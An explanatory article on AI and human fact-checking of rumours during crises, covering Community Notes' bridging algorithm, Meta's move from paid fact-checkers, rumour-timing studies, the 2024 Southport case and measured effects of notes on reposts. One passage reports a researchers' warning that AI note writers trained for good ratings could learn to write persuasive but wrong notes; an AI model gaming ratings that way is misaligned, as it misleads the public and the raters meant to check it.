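# AI fact-checking of fast-spreading rumours during crises

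## What does checking a claim during a crisis involve, and who does it?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and telling people the answer. Newspapers and broadcasters have long checked their own journalists' articles before publication. Over the past twenty years, independent organisations have also taken up checking claims already in circulation, such as a minister's statistic or a photograph on social media. Their work gets harder during a disaster, an attack or the opening days of a war, because thousands of people post at once, few of them saw what happened, and the people who know most (police, engineers, hospital staff) have more urgent things to do than answer questions. Since 2025, AI systems have also been answering users' questions in public and writing a large share of the corrections on X, formerly Twitter. They write faster than people do, but in a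 crisis writing is often not the slowest part of a check.

A *rumour* is a claim that circulates before anyone has established whether it is true, and some rumours turn out to be true. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. A claim can be both. The false name that spread for the attacker after the Southport stabbings in England in July 2024 was misinformation from the first post, and it was also a rumour until someone established that it was false. A *correction* is a public statement that a circulating claim is false or misleading. A *verdict* is a checker's answer about a claim: true, false, mixed or cannot be verified. In the first hour of an emergency, "cannot be verified" is often the only accurate verdict.

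### The steps of a check and the four delays

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) describe four steps that fact-checkers around the world follow, according to earlier studies: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict, and writing up and communicating the result. The ten professional fact-checkers they interviewed, from Ukraine, Nigeria, India, Argentina and elsewhere, worked in much the same way.

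In a hypothetical case, a river floods a town, and at 14:05 somebody posts a video of a bridge collapsing, with a caption naming it as the town's main road bridge. At 14:40 a local reporter sees the post and decides that it matters, because an ambulance driver who believes it will take a longer route. The reporter cannot tell from the video alone which bridge it shows, so calls the roads authority, whose engineers reach the site at 15:50 and publish a photograph of the bridge still standing. By 16:10 the reporter has compared the photograph with the video and judged the claim false. The correction appears under the original post at 18:30.

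Four delays make up that afternoon. The first runs until someone notices the claim (35 minutes). The second is the *evidence delay*, the time between a claim's appearance and the first public evidence that can settle it (105 minutes). The third runs until a checker reaches a verdict (20 minutes), and the fourth until the platform displays the correction to the people who see the post (140 minutes). The first two overlap, because the engineers were on their way whether or not the reporter had noticed anything. So the total is not a plain sum:

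time to display = the longer of (noticing, evidence) + verdict + display = 105 + 20 + 140 = 265 minutes

The correction would still have appeared at 18:30 even if the reporter had noticed the post immediately. A machine that reached the verdict in one minute would have saved 19 of the 265 minutes.

If the video is instead old footage of a different bridge, already online with its true date and place, the evidence delay is zero. Noticing the claim and reaching a verdict together take 55 minutes, and a fast searcher could remove nearly all of that time. An AI system can help most in cases like this, and least with claims about something that happened ten minutes ago, when the photographs needed to check them may not have been taken yet.

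Even when a platform displays a correction, people who saw the post earlier can miss it. If the platform labels a video at 18:30, a driver who watched it at 15:00 won't know about the correction unless the platform notifies him.

### Who does the checking

Officials often supply the evidence as well as the correction. In the bridge case, the roads authority ended the evidence delay, which nobody else could have done. Officials' weakness is in reaching the public. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes short-handed US election officials who struggle to get attention for their corrections, and an audience that may dismiss anything official. In a war, officials are also a party to the dispute.

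Professional fact-checkers work for organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact in the United States, or for news agencies such as AFP. They monitor social media, take requests from readers, consult data and experts, and publish an article with a rating. There are few of them, and Warren and colleagues cite a count of fact-checking projects worldwide that levelled off in recent years and fell in 2024, amid limited funding and political pressure.

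Community Notes is X's system in which users write short corrections and other users' ratings determine which ones X displays. It began in January 2021 as a small US pilot called Birdwatch and took its current name in November 2022, when notes began to appear under posts. Contributors are volunteers who, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules.

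Chatbots answer faster than any other checker. Since March 2025 anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a public reply and ask "is this true?". The search company Perplexity has offered a similar service on X. These systems usually perform *retrieval*, which means they search for sources and base their reply on what they find. No one reviews the reply before it appears. *Fact check* (2025), an article from the German public broadcaster DW, reported that thousands of users were putting the question to Grok by May 2025. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told DW that chatbots can check facts "with some success" but should not be seen as fact-checking tools, because nobody knew how consistently they performed.

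The newest group is AI note writers, programs that propose Community Notes for people to rate. X announced the scheme on 1 July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025), and the first program joined on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on X's Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer they built produced 52% of the notes that X displayed broadly in June 2026. DiResta, who runs her own note writer, found that the six AI accounts that dominate the system all belong to X. An *AI verifier* is any AI system that gives a verdict or writes a correction, including chatbots and AI note writers.

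A chatbot can answer "true" or "I don't know", but an AI note writer only corrects posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, examined seven months of X's public data. All 31,464 AI-written notes labelled their target post misleading, probably because X's interface for programs accepts no other label.

These checkers also rely on one another. R Street Institute found that the AI writers heavily cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, AP and AFP's fact-checkers, and that every AI note included at least one link. In the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, said that volunteers' notes work only when their writers have accurate journalism to draw on. AFP earns money from Meta's fact-checking programme, so Chetwynd has an interest here, but the citation data support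 his point. When a claim is new, the AI writer depends on the same reporter and engineers as everyone else.

### How Community Notes decides what to display

Contributors rate each proposed note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. A plain majority vote would let the larger political camp put its notes on the other camp's posts, so X uses a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring method that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. X's staff cannot edit notes.

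Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of it as one equation. The rating that a user *u* gives a note *n* is modelled as

rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is raters' general tendency to approve of notes, and i<sub>u</sub> is how generous this particular rater is. The factors f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software infers this scale from who has agreed with whom in the past, without anyone declaring a political position. The note's helpfulness score is i<sub>n</sub>, the remaining approval that viewpoint cannot account for.

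Two hypothetical notes show the effect. Each has ten ratings, eight helpful (1) and two not helpful (0). One camp is at +1 on the viewpoint scale and the other at −1, and differences in raters' generosity are left out. The first note's eight supporters all come from the +1 camp and its two critics from the −1 camp. A base level of 0.5 and a note position of 0.5 reproduce those ratings exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The second note has five raters from each camp, and four in each approve. Viewpoint makes no difference to these ratings, so the note's position is 0 and its base level is 0.8. Both notes have 80% approval, but the second scores far higher, and X would display it.

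A note that passes gets *Helpful status* (X's full label is "Currently Rated Helpful"), and everyone then sees it under the post. If raters from across the scale reject it, X labels it not helpful. All other notes are labelled "Needs More Ratings", and most keep that label. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at ten ratings, which many notes never reach. Others get plenty of mostly favourable ratings, but only from one side, so X's software does not display them. Of the human-written notes in R Street Institute's data, 8.9% were displayed.

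The rating stage is a drawback during a crisis because it adds to the delay before a note is displayed, which was 140 minutes in the bridge example. Notes must go through it whether a human or an AI wrote them. The method also measures agreement rather than truth. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, warn that programs trained to earn good ratings could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. Agreement seems to have been a decent guide to accuracy so far. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. But those notes concerned a subject with a large published literature, and there is no such literature on an explosion that happened that morning.

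X's method reduces disagreement to a single scale, which creates a further difficulty in wars and ethnic violence. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected in *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout* that ethnicity, religion, language and caste can divide a society in ways that one scale does not capture. Two groups at opposite ends of the scale might then agree on a misleading note about a third.

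### From paid fact-checkers to user notes

Facebook's owner, Meta, used to pay professional organisations to check posts on its platforms. According to PolitiFact, one of its partners, Meta flagged suspicious content, and the fact-checkers chose which claims to examine and did their own reporting. Meta then reduced the spread of posts they had rated false or misleading and notified people who had shared them. Politicians' posts were exempt from checking.

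On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and adopt notes modelled on X's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a return to free expression. Testing began in March. Three weeks later Meta began showing notes publicly and shut down the US fact-checking programme. YouTube has tested a notes feature, and TikTok has introduced one called Footnotes.

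According to Meta's guide to the system, *Community Notes*, publication again requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. Notes can appear on politicians' posts. The largest practical difference from the old programme is that a note does not limit how many people see the post. Meta does notify some of the people who reposted or commented before the note appeared, which helps reach those who saw the claim early. It also still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

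Meta's output of Community Notes has grown from a very low base. In September 2025 the company reported that 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which about 6% (some 900) were published. A year later it reported 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and 200 million people in the US who had seen a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, criticises these figures because they come to 0.036 published notes per contributor and show little about effectiveness. Coverage also looks thin. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

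Published notes are also not always corrections. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes published in one month before the US midterm elections of November 2026, in line with Meta's own average of 240 a day. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some debunked politicians' claims, but many offered only opinion or unnecessary context.

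Meta is now testing Community Notes abroad. On 9 September 2026 it began tests in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, aiming to replace professional fact-checkers there too, though it set no date. The Oversight Board said the next day that notes were not a direct replacement, in a statement carried by The Straits Times in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In March the board had advised Meta not to introduce notes at all in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. Its reasons were that notes arrive late and in small numbers, that armed groups or governments could manipulate the ratings, and that people without safety or a stable internet connection cannot take part.

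During the Latin American test, the public cannot see any notes and the fact-checkers continue their work. Facebook users caught in a flood in Colombia therefore still have paid professionals checking what they see, while those in Texas depend on volunteers who must agree with one another before a note appears.

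## How fast do rumours spread in disasters and attacks, and how soon are they corrected?

Nearly everything researchers have measured about the timing of rumours comes from Twitter, mostly from posts written before 2018. At that time, Twitter let academics collect public posts in bulk and had no Community Notes or chatbot for users to question. The older figures therefore describe a different platform from today's, but they show how long journalists, officials and ordinary users took to settle a claim without AI.

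### Timing studies from the Twitter years

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) covers nine news events between August 2014 and March 2015. Five were breaking news: the Ferguson protests in the United States, the shooting at Canada's parliament, the siege of a Sydney café, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris and the Germanwings crash in the Alps. The other four were single rumours, such as a report that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto, which led some people to queue.

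Journalists on the team tracked the events as they happened. The researchers collected heavily retweeted posts, and the journalists identified those containing a rumour. Once the facts emerged, the journalists marked each rumour true, false or still unverified and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled the matter. The time from a rumour's first post to that tweet is roughly its evidence delay, measured on Twitter alone.

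The team then studied a random sample of 330 threads, each a post with its replies. Of these, 159 contained a true rumour, 68 a false one, and 103 an unresolved one. The median true rumour took about 2 hours to settle, and the median false one took over 14. Both figures are probably too low, because the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 129 of the 227 that proved true or false. The others may have been settled outside Twitter, or after the team stopped collecting tweets.

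Zubiaga and colleagues counted retweets in 15-minute steps and found that a post about an unverified rumour drew a burst of retweets in its first minutes, which faded in less than 20. A correction after fourteen hours comes more than forty times as late. A rumour can outlive its first post because other people post it again, and each new post can have its own burst. A late correction may reach the readers of those copies, but most people who passed on the original will already have done so.

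Readers had few clues to whether an unsettled rumour was true. Posts supporting the rumour drew by far the most retweets, and posts denying it drew the fewest, whether or not the denial was right. Links, pictures and quotations were little help in telling true rumours from false ones. Before the rumours were settled, 89% of posts about the median false rumour offered some sort of evidence, compared with 85% of posts about the median true rumour.

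Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, are usually cited as evidence that false claims travel faster than true ones. They started from the verdicts of six fact-checking websites, looked for replies on Twitter that linked to those sites, and traced each reply back to the post it answered. This gave them about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets from a single post) from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people.

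True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Accounts that spread falsehoods had fewer followers, so popularity does not explain the gap. After allowing for followers, activity and account age, false stories were an estimated 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Novelty may be the reason, as false rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate.

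*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) reports that Juul and Ugander, in a later reanalysis, concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are. On this account, each person who sees a false story is more likely to pass it on than someone who sees a true one.

This finding may not carry over well to emergencies. The cascades all concerned claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, natural disasters were the smallest of the seven topics, and the gap between true and false claims was widest for politics. Zubiaga and colleagues' sample, drawn mostly from attacks and other breaking news, showed the opposite pattern. Among posts supporting a rumour that was still unresolved, those whose rumour later proved true drew more retweets. I would not use either finding to predict which of two claims will spread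 further in the first hour of a flood.

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, measured the lag between false articles and fact-checks. Between October 2015 and January 2016, they collected about 1.29 million tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. After smoothing out the daily rhythm, they compared the two volumes over time and found that they matched best with fact-checks trailing by about 13 hours. *Hoaxy* describes this result as preliminary. The lag is between total volumes, so it doesn't show that any particular article was fact-checked 13 hours later, and few of the articles were about disasters. The survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) gives a 12-hour average, which comes from earlier studies.

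### Hurricane Sandy, the Japan earthquake and the Boston bombing

Studies of single disasters give a more uneven picture than these medians. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, a report spread that the floor of the stock exchange had flooded. Shao and colleagues mention that a correction followed in less than an hour. The claim concerned one well-known building, and somebody inside could look. Pictures were harder to check. The 2018 survey describes a study of eight fake images from the same storm, which people shared almost twice as much as real ones. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to set up a rumour-control web page.

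After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people warned one another to carry umbrellas because the rain might contain harmful chemicals. Takayasu and colleagues (2015) counted retweets of the warning and of later tweets calling it false. According to a summary by Zubiaga and colleagues, the warning spread less once the corrections appeared. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one rumour, and following that rumour's advice required little more than carrying an umbrella.

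The bombs at the Boston Marathon exploded at 14:49 on 15 April 2013. According to *Information spreading during emergencies and anomalous events* (2017), the FBI published photographs of two suspects on 18 April, and police arrested the surviving one the next day, almost 102 hours after the explosions. Twitter users had days to guess who was responsible, and online groups falsely accused a missing student. Starbird and colleagues (2014) examined three false rumours from the bombing and found 44, 18 and 5 supporting tweets for every denial. Other researchers had found roughly equal numbers of supporters and deniers after the 2010 earthquake in Chile. Procter and colleagues found that users also corrected one another during the 2011 riots in England, though slowly.

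How well crowds correct rumours varies too much for a single generalisation. It depends heavily on whether anyone outside the authorities can see the answer. In Chile, millions of people had felt the earthquake and could look around them, but in Boston nobody in the crowd on Twitter knew who had planted the bombs.

### What researchers have measured since

There is little recent data on timing. Wack, Duskin and Hodel's *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) covers an election rather than an emergency, but its method is better than Shao's because it follows individual claims. The researchers took 135 rumours about the 2022 US midterms, which several academic groups had logged as they appeared, and manually verified the earliest post for each. Two of them then searched Google for fact-checks of every rumour.

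The study found fact-checks for 63 of the 135 election rumours, or 47%. The median check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, by which time 79% of the posts spreading it were already out. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. This uneven coverage is worrying in an election and would be worse in a flood, where a local claim about a blocked road or a closed shelter may matter most.

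The research gap is even wider for the disasters of 2024 to 2026. Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truth Discovery*, cite reviews showing that 92% of the research from 2010 to 2023 on machine learning and false information in crises concerned COVID-19. They studied Reddit posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in 2024, and the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Using an AI model with web search, they extracted 914 false claims about the hurricanes and 557 about the fires, then asked people to judge how believable and how harmful a sample of these claims were. They did not measure how fast the claims spread or how soon they were corrected.

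Users on X usually object to a false post quickly. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of the misleading posts in its sample had a reply disputing them before anyone had written the first Community Note. Replies that linked to a fact-check were slower, and about half of them came after the first note. Because users can object within seconds and without evidence, the early replies are a better measure of suspicion than of how soon users know a post is false.

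### Southport, hour by hour

The best-documented recent case is the attack in Southport, in north-west England, on 29 July 2024, when a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class. A crowd attacked the town's mosque the following evening. Nobody has published a statistical study of the rumours, but reporters, researchers and MPs have established when most of the steps in their spread and correction happened.

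In *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions*, the BBC's verification team traced the posts. The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots* reports the police denial. *From rumours to riots* (2024), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank that studies extremism, counts mentions of the false name. The chief constable of Merseyside Police, Serena Kennedy, gave her account to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The second column counts hours from about 11:50, the approximate time of the attack, because the BBC places 16:49 five hours after it.

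| Time | Hours after the attack | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July, just after 13:00 | 1 | Police say they have detained a male and seized a knife | BBC |
| about 14:50 | 3 | A local man writes on LinkedIn that a "migrant" did it | BBC |
| 16:23 | 4½ | A website based in India shares the LinkedIn post as "confirmed" | BBC |
| 16:49 | 5 | A false name for the attacker appears on X | BBC |
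| 17:25 | 5½ | Police say they have arrested a 17-year-old from Banks, Lancashire | BBC |
| about 17:50 | 6 | Organisers of a protest open a Telegram group | BBC |
| 17:51 | 6 | A site called Channel3 Now posts an article on the attack, with false claims about the suspect | The Independent |
| about 19:20 | 7½ | Police add that the suspect was born in Cardiff | BBC |
| 30 July, shortly after 12:00 | 24 | Police say that the name on social media is incorrect | The Independent |
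| 15:00 | 27 | The false name has had over 30,000 mentions on X, from over 18,000 accounts | ISD |
| 19:40 | 32 | About 70 people move towards the mosque; violence starts within seven minutes of their arrival | Home Affairs Committee |
| about 21:00 | 33 | TikTok's search box still suggests the false name | ISD |

Three gaps follow from the table.

false name to police denial: 16:49 to 12:00 the next day = 19 hours 11 minutes

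police denial to the first violence: 12:00 to about 19:45 = 7 hours 45 minutes

false name to the first violence: about 27 hours

The denial came "shortly after midday", so the first gap is a little longer than stated here and the second a little shorter. Nineteen hours is somewhat longer than the 14 hours that Zubiaga and colleagues found for false rumours a decade earlier.

The LinkedIn post had only a few hundred readers before LinkedIn took it down, but screenshots of it got more than three million views on X, by the BBC's count. Some of the accounts that posted them had paid for X's blue tick, which gives posts more prominence. The actor and activist Laurence Fox reposted the false name at 17:09. ISD found the name in X's list of trending topics. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher quoted in The Independent, counted at least 27 million impressions on posts stating or guessing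 that the attacker was Muslim, a migrant, a refugee or a foreigner.

ISD's total of 30,000 mentions includes three hours of posts made after the denial, some of which must have repeated the denial rather than the rumour. A count from an earlier case has the same problem. After a stabbing attack at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, in April 2024, social media users named an innocent man as the attacker, and an Australian television channel repeated the name. His name drew 72,000 mentions, but many of those posts were attempts to debunk the claim, according to *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025).

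### Why a false claim takes longer to settle

Zubiaga and colleagues found that true rumours took a median of 2 hours to resolve and false ones 14 hours. They think this is probably, at least in part, because one good observation can confirm that something happened, whereas showing that it didn't may mean checking everywhere it could have happened.

A hypothetical search gives an idea of the size of the effect. A rumour says that a second gunman is hiding in a college with 60 rooms, and police need four minutes for each room. If he exists, and is as likely to be in one room as another, they will find him on average about halfway through:

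average time if the rumour is true = (60 + 1) ÷ 2 × 4 = 122 minutes

time if the rumour is false = 60 × 4 = 240 minutes

Searching alone makes the false rumour take about twice as long to settle. The measured medians differ by a factor of seven, so other causes must account for the rest of the difference.

Confirming a true rumour is often routine, because police forces and hospitals announce deaths, arrests and closures as part of their ordinary work. A false rumour needs a separate denial, and before officials can issue one they have to hear of the claim, decide that it deserves an answer and find someone who can rule it out. That last step sometimes depends on a single test or a single person. In Lokoja, Nigeria, in April 2024, a video alleged that an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever had killed a student at a hospital. The state's health commissioner could dismiss the claim only after the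 patient's test for Lassa fever came back negative, as *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) recounts. When Vladimir Putin dropped out of public view in March 2015, rumours of illness and a palace coup ran for ten days, until he appeared and denied that he had been ill.

Some false claims can be checked sooner because the evidence already exists. After the 2024 hurricanes, people falsely posted that the $750 FEMA offered to survivors was a loan, but FEMA had already set the terms of the payment. Other claims can become true or false while people are checking them. Yao and colleagues point out that casualty counts and evacuation orders are revised constantly, and a figure that was right at noon can be wrong by 3 p.m.

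Reasoning from an absence of evidence hardly mattered at Southport, because the police had the suspect in custody. By 17:25, 36 minutes after the false name appeared, they had published his age and the village where he lived, so they presumably knew his name as well. The evidence against the false name was kept from the public for the remaining eighteen and a half hours before the correction.

That silence was partly due to the law. The suspect was under 18, and UK law restricts the publication of a young suspect's name. British police also say little about any suspect before trial, because publishing material that could prejudice a jury can be contempt of court. Kennedy told MPs that her force would normally release a suspect's age, home area and place of arrest. But neither rule stops the police from saying that a rumoured name is wrong, and they did so on the Tuesday.

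There is still an argument for caution, because if a force denies every false name, people can infer that a name it doesn't deny is correct. Merseyside Police's statement referred only to "a name" shared on social media. The fact-checking charity Full Fact had to ask which name they meant, and published the reply in *Incorrect name for Southport stabbings suspect circulates online*. A person or program searching for the false name would have found it in that article but not in the police statement.

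The restriction on stating the suspect's religion was real. Online posts called him a Muslim, and attacks on Muslims were rising. Kennedy said that Merseyside recorded about 170 hate crimes that week, compared with about 130 normally. On the evening of 31 July, before announcing the charges, she wanted to state his religion and that of his parents. Her staff sent the draft to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, at about 21:30. A local prosecutor came to police headquarters, argued against including the religion for about 90 minutes, and prevailed. At 23:30 the national CPS press office emailed to say that the religion could be included. Nobody at the police saw the email in time, and Kennedy read out the statement without the religion at about midnight. By then the false name, which implied that the suspect was Muslim, had been circulating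 for 55 hours.

Kennedy complained that the protocol on what police may tell the media was 19 years old and predated Telegram. The Home Affairs Committee agreed with her, and its report, *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), found the guidance unfit for the age of social media, according to the BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews terrorism legislation for the government, went further and told the BBC that the law as it stood "stokes the risk of online disinformation". He proposed letting the media report a suspect's name, nationality and age where there is no substantial risk of prejudicing a trial.

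### What an earlier correction could have changed

The riot began almost eight hours after the police had denied the name. I think a faster denial might still have made a difference, but the case that it would have is weaker than it looks.

If the police had denied the name at 17:25 on the Monday, in the statement that gave the suspect's age, the denial would have come 26 minutes before Channel3 Now's post, which drew close to two million views, and before the organisers opened their Telegram group. It would also have given platforms a basis to act. ISD argues that platforms could treat the name as plainly false once the police had spoken. Until then, a moderator who removed it would have been guessing. With the earlier denial, posts promoting the name that evening and the next morning would have contradicted the police from the start.

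The false name was only one part of the story, however. The claim that the attacker was a migrant had appeared two hours before the name, and the posts said he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before. The police in effect corrected this claim at about 19:20 on the Monday, some two and a half hours after the false name appeared, when they said he had been born in Cardiff. Kennedy explained that detectives had at first known only that he had moved from there, so the correction came about as soon as the evidence allowed. The organising continued even though the correction was public a full day before the riot.

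An early denial would also have met suspicion, because many of the people it needed to persuade did not trust the source. The man who wrote the LinkedIn post later wrote that BBC News was lying. A BBC crew at the riot heard shouts of "You're fake left-wing news". On the Tuesday afternoon Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform UK party, published a video wondering whether the truth was being withheld, and by the next morning it had 2.5 million views.

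Older research suggests that an authoritative denial reduces belief in a rumour but does not end it. In a study from the 1940s that Zubiaga and colleagues describe, 69% of a group of US students believed that the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than officials admitted. After President Roosevelt had addressed the rumours, 46% of a comparable group believed it. That is a substantial fall, but nearly half were still unconvinced by the denial, and fewer than a hundred people were enough to start the attack on the mosque.

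MPs asked Kennedy whether releasing more on 29 July might have kept the disorder from escalating. "It is difficult to say it would have stopped the disorder," she replied, and declined to go further. Official findings on the role of the posts are firmer. The media regulator Ofcom found a "clear connection" between the violence and posts on social media and messaging apps, and Hall called the false claims "plausibly connected to some of the violence". The police inspectorate HMICFRS, after more than 210 interviews, was more guarded about causes in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*. It found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned the unrest, called the causes complex, and said the speed and volume of online content had further fuelled the unrest's spread. None of them estimated what a correction at a given hour would have achieved, and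 neither has the statutory Southport Inquiry. The inquiry's first phase dealt with the attack and the agencies that had known the attacker beforehand, according to Serjeants' Inn, a set of barristers' chambers.

An AI verifier could not have supplied the missing fact at 16:49. The accurate verdict on the name was "cannot be verified", and a system could have added at once that the police had named nobody. It might also have noticed that the post put the suspect on an "MI6 watch list", although MI5 handles terrorism inside the UK. That was a fair reason to distrust the post from the first minute. It is unclear how many readers this would have persuaded, since so many did not believe the police.

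The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, recommended that police speak sooner. Its head, Sir Andy Cooke, wanted forces to "fill the information void with the truth", as quoted by Rowe in *Report on police response to summer riots*. HMICFRS also warned that in a national emergency the potential harm from a post is "near instant". If that is right, even a prompt denial would lag behind the harm. But the disorder spread from Southport to more than 20 other places, as *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States* (2025) notes in its account of Ofcom's letter to the government. In those places, the denial of the name came a day or more before the violence and was already public when people decided whether to go out. Yet the false claims kept circulating. Manzi and Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, repeated ISD's TikTok searches months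 later and were still offered disinformation about the attack.

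## How much does a correction still achieve when it arrives hours late?

Three teams have compared thousands of posts on X that got a correction early, late or never. They combined the minute at which each Community Note gained Helpful status, which X publishes, with minute-by-minute repost counts, which X sells. All three found that a note cuts later reposts by about half or somewhat more, but that most reposts have usually happened by then. None of them separated emergencies from other subjects, so their figures describe misleading posts in general.

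### What a note does to later reposts

*Difference-in-differences* estimates a note's effect by comparing the change in reposts of posts that got a note with the change for similar posts that didn't. Counting reposts only before and after a note would overstate its effect, because sharing dies down anyway. Comparing only posts with and without notes could also mislead, since the two groups may differ from the start. Suppose a post falls from 100 reposts an hour before its note appears to 20 an hour afterwards, while a similar post without a note falls from 100 to 50 over the same hours. The second post shows that 50 of the first post's fall of 80 would have happened anyway.

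effect of the note = (20 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) − 1 = −60%

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Users had proposed notes on all of them, but X displayed a note on only 36,082. The researchers paired each post that had a displayed note with similar posts that did not, using factors such as the author's followers and the post's topic. They then compared reposts in the four hours before each note appeared with reposts in the twelve hours after. Displaying a note cut later reposts by 61.2% on average, and the reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% by the twelfth. X's recommendation software does not demote posts with notes, so the drop came from people choosing not to share them.

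Comparing posts whose proposed notes succeeded with posts whose notes failed can mislead, because the second group may be less clearly false and its audience may lose interest at a different rate. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) addresses this by looking only at notes close to the display threshold, a helpfulness score of 0.40. It compares 575 tweets whose notes scored between 0.40 and 0.43 with 711 whose notes scored between 0.37 and 0.40. Notes just above and just below the threshold are similar, except that everyone can see those above it. Retweets fell by 49.1% when the note was displayed.

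Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that notes reduced subsequent reposts by 46.1%. They compared each of 6,757 noted posts from March to June 2023 with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts without notes. They chose the weights so that the control's views, replies, likes and reposts tracked those of the real post until the note appeared, and treated any gap after that as the note's effect. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had arrived an hour earlier and, as expected, found no effect in that extra hour.

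| Study | Period | Compared with | Reposts after the note | All reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | Tweets whose notes just missed the threshold | −49.1% | −16.3% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | March to June 2023 | Weighted averages of posts without notes | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | Matched posts without displayed notes | −61.2% | −14.9% |

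The gap between 46% and 61% seems to arise mostly because the studies covered different periods. For the four months that Slaughter's team studied, Chuai's monthly estimates run from 45.6% to 55.2%. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), an earlier version of the Chuai study, puts the effect at about 25% in the first month after the US launch and about 70% in the twenty-first. Renault and both co-authors also worked on the Chuai study, so those two studies are not independent. Slaughter's team is separate and used a different method, so its agreement with the others is the better reason to trust the result.

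Some evidence suggests a smaller effect. X ran a randomised test when it introduced Community Notes and found 25% to 34% fewer likes and reposts, though it has not released the data. A 2023 study by Chuai and colleagues found no significant drop in engagement after the launch. That study looked only at final totals, which Renault and colleagues argue cannot isolate what happened after a note appeared.

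A note that halves later reposts removes only about 12% to 16% of all reposts, as the last column of the table shows. Those percentages apply only to posts on which X eventually displayed a note, about 15% of the posts in Chuai's data.

### How late the notes are

The *repost half-life* is the time a post takes to get half of the reposts it receives in a set period. Using each post's first 36 hours, Chuai and colleagues put the half-life at 6.25 hours for posts that got a note and 5.75 hours for the rest. In Renault's data, half of all retweets came within 5 hours and 80% within 16.

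Notes are much slower. Renault's team found a mean delay of 15.5 hours between a tweet and its visible note, and a median of 14.3. In Chuai's larger sample the median was 18.1 hours. Of the notes that eventually became visible, X displayed only 13.5% within 5.75 hours, and the fastest took 74 minutes.

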